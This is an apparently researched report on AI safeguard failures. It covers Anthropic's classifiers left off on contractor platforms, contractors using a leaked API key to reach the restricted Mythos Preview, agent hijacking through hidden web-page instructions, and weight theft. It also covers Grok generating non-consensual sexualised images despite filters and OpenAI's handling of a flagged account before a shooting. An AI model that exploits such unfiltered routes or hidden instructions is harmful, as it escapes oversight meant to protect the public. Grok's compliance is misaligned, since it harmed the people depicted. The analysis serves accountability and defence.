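Trusted-access programmes admit only people or organisations that the company has approved in advance. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, in this way because of its hacking abilities. The trade magazine Security Management reported that Anthropic initially gave access to 40 British and American organisations that supply technology for critical infrastructure. That same month, Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorised access. The programme, Project Glasswing, later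 expanded by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview. Restricting access presumably helped, since a reseller can't open thousands of accounts for a model that isn't on sale. However, each approved organisation has staff and suppliers who might lose a key or share one. If each has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

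$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

for 40 organisations, and about 85% for 190. The 1% is invented, but it illustrates why a restricted release gets harder to protect as it grows. Anthropic already sees groups trying to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

### Privacy and exclusion

These measures require companies to know more about their users, and many users have good reasons to object. A journalist or dissident may not want any company to hold a passport scan next to a record of their questions. Thieves also target collections of identity data. The hacktivist who used stolen keys built a search engine from leaked records, including national health identifiers, to let people look up supporters of a political movement by name.

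Businesses such as hospitals can have good reasons to keep their prompts private. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off its abuse monitoring, including the storage of their prompts, if they handle confidential or legally regulated data and the risk of misuse is low. But Anthropic argues that providers can't safely offer advanced biology capabilities without retaining some data, and the life scientists' platform supports this. A provider could verify an institution and still store nothing, but it would then have to trust the institution to monitor its own users.

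Monitoring also affects people who never agreed to it. Anthropic investigated Moonshot and DeepSeek by examining requests from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. It published descriptions of what some of them had been doing, without naming them. Moonshot and DeepSeek are mainly to blame for exposing their customers, but the customers had no chance to accept or refuse Anthropic's privacy terms.

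Country restrictions shut out far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Even the research that Anthropic linked to adversarial state institutions was mostly ordinary civilian science. Tighter checks on educational and start-up accounts are hard on students and new companies, who often have little paperwork to show. Someone who can afford a false identity may pass these checks more easily than an honest applicant without the right documents.

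The restricted release of Mythos Preview raised the same problem for defenders. Approved organisations could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, but a small hospital or a government outside the programme couldn't. Many of the approved organisations make technology that others depend on, so their repairs also protect people without access, though they don't help a hospital with software that none of these organisations makes.

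Companies can limit these drawbacks by requiring proof of identity only for access to the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does in its programmes for biology and security research. But scammers and propagandists who don't need those abilities could still return with little more than a new email address and phone number.

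## Access routes on which the safeguards did not run

When a safeguard is off on one route to a model, people using that route can avoid it without a stolen key or a false identity. A classifier reads only the traffic that the company's software sends to it. The company therefore has to know every route to its models, including those used by its own staff, contractors and outside testers, and make sure that the traffic on each one goes through the classifier.

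Say a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and 1% of traffic takes a route without the filter. If people with harmful aims choose their routes as everyone else does, the share of harmful requests that get through is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 0.06$$

or 6%, hardly worse than with no gap. But if half of these people hear about the open route and move to it, the share rises to

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.525$$

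or about 53%. Cutting the filter's miss rate from 5% to 1% would then bring the total down by only two percentage points. A small gap can do a lot of harm if the wrong people know about it.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

AI companies pay people to converse with their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation, which includes this work, among Anthropic's data sources. Outside vendors supply many of the workers, who use what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms.

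The second edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026, assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's models. It disclosed that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the contractor platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with such classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

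The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which the vendors' traffic also carried. It turned off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Testers can have a good reason to turn off blocking, such as seeing how the model itself responds, but it is much harder to think of a reason to turn off logging. With both off, the platforms appeared never to have received a dangerous question. If logging had been on, reviewers would probably have noticed the problem within weeks, since a later search found an average of three or four high-risk transcripts per day.

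Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still carries an October 2024 plan for users who needed looser filters. The chat app and the API would have standard safeguards, and partners who needed different ones would first go through "enhanced due diligence", so that careful vetting would make up for the missing filter. On the feedback platforms, however, Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors. It now says many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". Such actors are individuals or small groups with limited resources who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic adds in a footnote that a threat actor could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to get harmful answers out of a model.

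### What the review could find

Without logs, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, but no clearly concerning misuse.

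Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The company thinks a model can meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon only through repeated use over weeks (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

That conclusion is probably right. Most of these people were doing a paid job, and few had reason to suspect that a filter was missing. If many of them had openly asked for help with a weapon, the review would almost certainly have caught some of them.

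The review is weaker evidence about a careful threat actor. A red-teamer's harmful questions look like part of the job, so a threat actor could hide best in the red-teaming transcripts. Staff read only about 8% of the 378 that were flagged. If 35 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all 35 about one time in twenty.

Short conversations don't rule out long projects either. The average worker had about 2,660 exchanges, or roughly eight a day for eleven months. A search for high-risk transcripts would have missed a project spread over fifty chats, none of which looked high-risk. The Next Web describes a check of what people typed. If Sonnet 5 didn't also read the answers, as the live classifiers do, a disguised request would have been more likely to get past it.

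*Anthropic Risk Report*, from the newsletter thezvi (2026), disputes Anthropic's argument that a dangerous user needs weeks of help. A group that already has most of what it needs may be stuck on one step that a single conversation could solve. The argument works better for novices, who would get stuck again at the next step.

More than a thousand of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from people assigned to ask for harmful content. Some of these people must have received answers that a working classifier would have blocked. They may have assumed that the filter was off on purpose, and evidently nothing they saw led anyone to close the gap before April.

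Anthropic says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi agrees, and suggests that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a route around them rather than a jailbreak. A company can look for such routes by regularly testing each one with a question the classifier should block, and raising an alarm if an answer comes back. This would have exposed the faulty setting even with the logging off. But it works only for routes on the company's list, and Anthropic's list did not include the feedback platforms.

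### The February rating

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026), published nine months after the gap opened, rated the risk of the company's models helping someone produce a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It counted real-time classifiers and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. At the time, thousands of people whom only the vendors had vetted were using Anthropic's models with no biological classifier.

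Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", even though the company had set out to assess its activities as a whole and had included models it ran only internally. A complete list of models doesn't reveal this kind of gap, because the same model can have a filter on one access route and not on another.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February report before the gap came to light, but it was also unlikely to find the gap because it looked only at the section on automated research and development.

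In August Anthropic raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low". Readers can conclude that Anthropic had been overconfident, but not by how much, because, as thezvi points out, the difference between the two ratings has no strict definition.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company about a second problem on the feedback platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, and had used models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking biological content.

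Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of receiving a tip about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's files or reached customer data. The response was fast, but for weeks before the tip, Anthropic's monitoring had evidently not stopped people from using a key they weren't supposed to have, even though the key gave them access to one of the company's most closely guarded models.

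According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. Thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, but worries far more that someone used the access for distillation. Anthropic later said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which partly eases that concern.

News outlets had apparently covered the same incident in April. VKTR, citing Bloomberg, describes a group on the chat platform Discord that tracks unreleased AI models and tries to get access to them. The group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, by guessing the model's location and using the access of someone employed by an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The month, model and vendor access match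 the later disclosure. The method seems different, but the group could have both guessed the model's location and used a flaw that exposed a key in the same break-in.

The online forum group apparently had help from an insider, so, contrary to what one commentator told Fortune (2026), its access doesn't imply that China already had access. But an intelligence service has more money and patience for finding an insider, and Anthropic admits that a threat actor could probably have got hired.

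### Apps, developer interfaces and older models

The products companies sell to the public also differ in their safeguards, often by design. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, the chat app and the API have the same standard classifiers, so a harmful question should get the same treatment on both. But in its own app, Anthropic also sets the model's standing instructions and can suspend an individual user who breaks the rules. Through the API, a developer writes the instructions and chooses the model. If one of the developer's customers misuses it, Anthropic may have to choose between cutting off the whole business and leaving the abuser connected.

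For API customers with zero data retention, a classifier can still screen each request as it arrives. But if the feedback platforms had also retained no data, Anthropic could not have reviewed the missing eleven months.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. This would help with account-level monitoring, including of attackers who use stolen keys and accounts against the customers who own them, going after the customers' own systems and data. Anthropic says it caught several such attacks only by looking at many requests over time. ai.rud.is expects some highly regulated customers to leave over the change.

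Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is public and has classifiers that block a broader range of content, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who gets into an invited organisation's account therefore gets the abilities that Fable 5 blocks, without having to defeat its extra classifiers.

Companies also keep selling older models with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6 with classifiers alongside Claude Sonnet 4, whose protections were mostly training to refuse harmful requests and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic justified the difference by saying that Sonnet 4 was noticeably less capable in biology and chemistry. Three months later, it found the avian influenza researcher, who had done weeks of work on Sonnet 4.

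Anthropic said in September that it had added stronger biology safeguards to its latest models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). This leaves a gap in the older models unless Anthropic also adds filters to them or withdraws them. Withdrawing a model disrupts customers who have built and tested software around it, so a company has a commercial reason to leave this kind of gap open.

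New safeguards can also reach some routes before others. To make Claude less useful to companies that copy it, Anthropic has a small model paraphrase the notes Claude writes between the steps of a task. As of mid-July 2026, this defence covered only Fable 5 and not the Opus models, which Moonshot mostly used. A bug had also limited the defence on one of the routes for a few days after Fable 5 launched.

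According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that is only weak evidence that rivals have no such gaps. AI labs commonly use outside contractors for work such as testing models, according to the Financial Review, cited by Jungco in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, so the other companies probably have similar routes to check. Outsiders can test a public chatbot by asking it harmful questions, as GAO did, but to test a contractor platform they would have to be hired to work on it. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problems.

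### Deliberate exemptions

Some testers need a model without its usual filters, because when a filter blocks an answer, they can't see what the model could have done. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking classifiers disabled. But each exemption creates another access route, and the company has to control who can use it.

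Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that, after incidents in outside testers' environments, the company asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A similar error occurred on the feedback platforms, where a setting for one group ended up applying to another.

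An outsider might also exploit an exemption without a key, by hiding instructions on a web page that an AI agent may read and follow while browsing. If the agent is exempt from the classifiers, they don't screen what it does for the attacker. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that people who want free use of its models already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents, yet no significant scheme of this kind is known to have succeeded.

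This is reasonable evidence that such hijacking is difficult, but it is weaker evidence about weapons makers than about people reselling free access. Resellers need a large and steady supply, while a weapons maker could put up with an unreliable method that worked for a few sessions. This difference matters less if Anthropic is right that help with a weapon takes weeks of sustained use.

### Models outside the company's control

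Anthropic was eventually able to close the gap on its feedback platforms because the models ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over downloaded copies. It may publish a classifier with the model, but whoever downloads the files decides whether to run it. People can also often train away the refusals built into the model. The developer can forbid misuse in the licence, but it has no logs to show who breaks the terms and no accounts to close.

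If the developer later finds a weakness, it can release a better version, but the old files keep working for everyone who has them. It also can't review transcripts as Anthropic did, because any that are kept are on the users' machines. The independence that put Mali's surveillance platform beyond Anthropic's reach is also valuable to a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers.

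Open-weight models also raise doubts about how much the filters on hosted models achieve. ai.rud.is offers the opinion that GLM 5.3, which is free for anyone to use, is as capable as Mythos 5, which remains restricted. It gives no test results, and the best open-weight models have tended to trail the leading hosted ones by some months. Still, once an open-weight model can do a harmful task well enough, a filter on a hosted model mainly stops people who don't know about the alternative or can't run it.

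Anthropic's risk reports assess both the risk that its models add to what other developers' systems already make possible and the total risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. An equally capable open-weight model would reduce the first risk to almost nothing without changing the second. A company that looked only at the first could use other developers' lack of safeguards to justify dropping its own.

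Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could use it much as they would an open-weight model. Anthropic designed its current protections for model weights to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new and advanced attack methods, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop those. In May 2025, the month it introduced its biological classifiers, Anthropic amended its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in general. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

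Anthropic's current protections include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit helps because the files are large. At ten megabytes per second, for example, copying one terabyte would take about 28 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as its other defences improve, because stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation make it harder to get Claude's abilities any other way.

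## Grok and the release of image tools with weak safeguards

The failure of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was public, unlike the missing filter on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which went unnoticed for eleven months. xAI had made Grok's image feature available to every user of X, the social network that Musk also owns. In late December 2025, people began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children. Within two weeks it had posted well over a million sexualised pictures, according to two separate estimates.

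xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceXAI. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the subsidiary's current name as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### How image editing on X worked

Anyone with an X account could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag the Grok account and describe a change, without asking the person pictured. Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where its readers could see it.

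*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives the fullest account of how this came about. It is the result of a five-month investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. xAI let the Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original image. On December 23 and 24 it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button opened the picture on Grok's website. People could also use Grok in a private chat within X or in a separate app, and what they made there stayed private unless they shared it.

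So the basic design had been in place for about eight months. The later changes made the results more lifelike and the feature easier to find, but none added a check on consent. Because Grok replied in public, each picture was published when it was made, which made the harm worse. Onlookers presumably also learned from these replies what to ask for.

xAI says it had filters at the time. Some classifiers looked for keywords such as "child", and the company compared images with lists of known abuse material. Neither is much use against edited photographs. The photograph itself supplies the subject, so the words of the request may contain nothing suspicious, and a newly made picture won't be on a list of known ones. A classifier that examined the finished picture could catch both problems. xAI says it filtered outputs too, but evidently not well enough.

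Before the launch, xAI's privacy assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail. It proposed limiting what people could do without logging in, so that xAI could close the accounts of those who misused the tools. That is a reasonable defence against a few offenders, but it doesn't help much against large numbers of them, a possibility xAI didn't consider in the assessment. The assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk.

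xAI also made no separate assessment of the Grok account on X. It reasoned that the account only combined two things Grok already did, which were making an image and posting it. The commissioner's office thought the combination needed its own assessment, and the events bear this out, since most of the reported abuse happened through that account.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found a similar gap in the reports that X must send the European Union about risks on its platform. None of the three reports X had filed assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

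### From the first complaints to the January limits

X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that they became aware of the problem on December 28, 2025. That day the Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. On January 2 it posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards" and said they were being fixed urgently. The model writes the account's posts, usually in response to users' prompts, so it is doubtful that anyone at xAI approved the wording. News reports nonetheless treated this as an admission by the company.

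X put the responsibility on users. In a statement from its Safety account, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.

The first technical limits came on January 8. X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and xAI says it also stopped the account from making sexualised images of identifiable people. xAI didn't extend the second measure to the private chat or the separate app until January 14, when X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Until then, users blocked by that measure on the public account could take the same photograph to Grok's website.

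Charging for access links each request to a payment method and probably removed most casual users, but it does not protect the person in the photograph if a subscriber can still make the picture. The nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in over half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December, and in close to 10% of those from January 13 and 14. The January 8 measures therefore reduced such images substantially but did not come close to eliminating them, although some of the remaining 10% may have been harmless.

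The companies say they started their crisis protocol on December 28, but they took more than ten days to introduce the first technical limits. The best-known estimate of the damage covers December 29 to January 8, so all the harm it counts occurred after the companies knew about the problem. X later wrote in its privacy assessment that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol, a claim the commissioner's office rejected.

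### The estimate of three million images

That estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X during those eleven days, and classified them with the help of AI. It judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Of the sample, 101 were sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaling up gives the two published figures:

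$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}300$$

If the sample was random, the sampling error for the first figure is about 1% either way. The error for the second is larger because it rests on a count of only 101, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of that range, not a minimum. CCDH also judged how old people looked, which differs from applying a legal definition.

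CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images depends more on judgement than on sampling, since someone has to decide what counts as sexualised and who looks like a child. CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million therefore probably include some pictures of adults who had agreed and some of people who don't exist. But the estimate leaves out everything people made in private chats and in the separate app. xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had no reliable way to count harmful images there, so the total for all of Grok is unknown.

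Other counts support the general scale. The New York Times estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with CCDH's 270,000 a day for men, women and children together. According to Computer Weekly, AI Forensics started from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire. The methods and definitions differ, but all the results suggest that sexualised pictures were one of the main uses of the public tool.

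X was also slow to remove the images. On January 15, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that images stayed reachable at their direct addresses even after X had removed the posts. X told the commissioner that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That figure depends on users reporting images, so it is a poor measure of how many there were.

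### Whether the restrictions held

Reuters tested them almost at once. Its reporters uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented or would be humiliated. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round, around the time of the January 14 announcement, and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round in late January. The drop could be due to chance. Reuters published the results on February 3 and reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama had declined the same or nearly the same requests. It also found that Grok's public account was producing far fewer sexualised pictures than before.

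The two findings are consistent because xAI had dealt with the publicly visible part of the problem, but the model would still make the images for users who asked in private. Private images can still be shared in a school group chat or used for blackmail, and outside researchers can't sample them as CCDH sampled the public ones.

In March, X told the Canadian investigators that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give the baseline. If the baseline was the high volume of early January, a great many images remained. xAI gave no figures for the separate app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from generating new ones, and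 it is easier to fix because the company can search its own servers.

By then xAI had told the commissioner about further changes. It said it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of images of minors, stopped non-paying users from making images in the app's main image section, and begun searching for harmful content without waiting for complaints. These changes address the right weaknesses, but the commissioner's office concluded that the companies hadn't shown that the changes worked.

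### What regulators have decided

Canada is the furthest along. On June 11, 2026, its privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that X and xAI had broken the law by launching the tool without, in his office's words, "appropriate safeguards from the outset". He also found that the companies had used people's photographs to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, for a purpose no reasonable person would consider appropriate.

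Dufresne recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that its safeguards were sufficient. He argued that a pause would give them a reason to fix things quickly, as Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports. They refused, saying their new safeguards made a suspension unwarranted, but agreed to annual outside audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics. A complete suspension would have affected many people making harmless pictures, but the companies could have offered to suspend only the editing of real people's photographs. The commissioner couldn't force a suspension because he has no power to impose fines or compel changes, as American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026) notes.

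Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, does have that power. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It opened an investigation into X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on October 14, still listed the case as open and gave no findings on Grok. On that date Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see age-restricted pornography on X, but this fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it.

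In the British case, Ofcom can examine whether X, which ran the site where people saw the images, assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading there. The investigation doesn't cover xAI, the company that could have prevented the images, because the law limits what Ofcom can do about images made by a standalone chatbot (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)).

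The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. It is examining, among other things, whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. X's €120 million fine of December 2025, which the press often mentions alongside this case, was for other matters, including deceptive design, as Bitdefender explains.

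JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* lists California and India among the jurisdictions responding to AI deepfakes. In January, California's attorney general opened an investigation and then sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The same month, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about Grok. Neither appears to have published a finding since.

On November 23, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok, the first states to do so according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their case is partly about consumer protection. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) accuses the operators of promoting X and Grok as safe. Courts haven't ruled on these claims.

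Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it hadn't enforced the ones it had. That is a fair complaint about the pace of the Commission's case, but the rules the Commission is applying concern what a platform does about risk, while the new one applies directly to whoever supplies the image tool. The British investigation can't reach that supplier.

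### The company's defence

X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". They said they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes, and that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. SpaceX repeated the argument in November. Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company said users had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to bypass its protections, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

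The defence is partly true. A person who asks for a sexualised picture of a classmate is to blame for it, and some users did disguise their requests. But the defence describes a jailbreak, and most of the evidence doesn't look like one. If about two thirds of the tool's public output was sexualised, ordinary users were routinely getting these pictures without the hours of improvisation that GAO's investigators needed to get past Grok and its rivals. Reuters' reporters openly told Grok that the subject hadn't agreed. Other companies' models refused those requests, so refusing them was clearly possible.

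The commissioner's office also rejected the legal version of the argument. Users supplied the photographs and prompts, but the companies built the tool, hosted it and made money from it. The office accepted that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on a general-purpose social network, but said the companies had created that difficulty by designing the feature as they did.

The two states go much further and allege that the weak safeguards were deliberate. Virginia's complaint, as The Record quotes it, says that Musk and his colleagues removed standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The company did advertise a spicy mode, but it is harder to establish whether it foresaw and accepted the abuse of real people's photographs. Its safety team was tiny and its risk assessment left out the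 riskiest product, but carelessness would explain both facts as well as intent would. The lawsuits may bring out internal messages that settle the matter. The company's intent makes little difference to the people in the pictures, because in either case xAI released the tool before anyone had properly tested how large numbers of people would use it.

### Microsoft's Designer and OpenAI's Sora 2

Two earlier image tools were misused in similar ways. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and one post had tens of millions of views before X removed it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's free image tool, Designer. The tool blocked celebrities' names, but users had found other ways to identify them. Microsoft tightened the tool's safeguards within days.

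A Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, had reported weaknesses in the underlying model, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the month before. Jones said Microsoft had told him to take down a public letter about them. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that the technique he reported didn't get past their filters, so it is unclear whether acting on his warning would have prevented the images. Microsoft blocked more prompts in March, after Jones took his complaints to regulators and the press.

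OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. This time the company had planned for consent by letting users put a living person in a video only if that person had recorded their face and voice and given permission. Historical figures were exempt, and users quickly made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On October 16, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased people opt out. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness had also appeared without permission. On October 20, OpenAI announced stronger protections jointly with Cranston and the actors' union.

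In all three cases, the company released the tool widely and tightened it after complaints became public. The safeguards in Designer and Grok both relied partly on the wording of requests, which users could change, even though the harm was in the resulting picture. Within days or a couple of weeks, Microsoft and OpenAI removed the specific ability that had drawn complaints, whereas Reuters could still get sexualised pictures from Grok a month after xAI learned of the problem. Swift, Cranston and King's estate had the support of lawyers, a union or a worldwide audience, while most of the people whose photographs Grok altered could only report the pictures to X.

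xAI could have adopted a permission check like Sora's, allowing edits to a real person's photograph only after that person had enrolled. Such a check would not have depended on judging the intent behind each request. It would still have made mistakes in recognising faces, and it would have blocked many harmless edits, such as putting a hat on a friend who had never enrolled. xAI could have blocked fewer harmless edits by applying the check only to changes in clothing or pose, but it would then have relied again on a classifier to identify those changes.

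## Warnings a company saw and did not pass to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account and the company closed it, but nobody told the police. Eight months later the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the secondary school and two at her family's home, according to Canadian authorities cited in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. Unlike Grok's filters, which barely worked, OpenAI's detection worked long before anyone was hurt, and the failure was in what the company did next.

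Public information about OpenAI's decision comes from three kinds of source, which are not equally reliable. OpenAI has admitted some facts in writing. People familiar with the matter gave reporters other details. Survivors, victims' families and the province have made further allegations in lawsuits, and no court has tested those allegations.

### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its test for a referral. In April the chief executive, Sam Altman,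 wrote to the town that "an apology is necessary" (Fortune, 2026).

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) describes a disagreement among staff that the letter doesn't mention. Its sources said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took her messages as a sign of real violence to come and urged leaders to contact the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. Both accounts can be true, since O'Leary describes what the company concluded and the newspaper's sources describe how it reached that conclusion.

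Teachers, students and a principal filed lawsuits on September 2 alleging that an internal OpenAI safety team recommended telling the police and that leaders vetoed the recommendation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia made much the same allegation when it sued later that month. An amended complaint, made public on December 8, identifies the team as a specialised unit of threat-assessment and counterterrorism professionals, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the complaint describes two rejected recommendations.

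If that is right, OpenAI's leaders overruled the people it employs to make this kind of judgement, which would be much worse than a panel of reviewers misreading an ambiguous case. The September suits said the decision was in the hands of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. His denial does not rule out that somebody else overruled the team.

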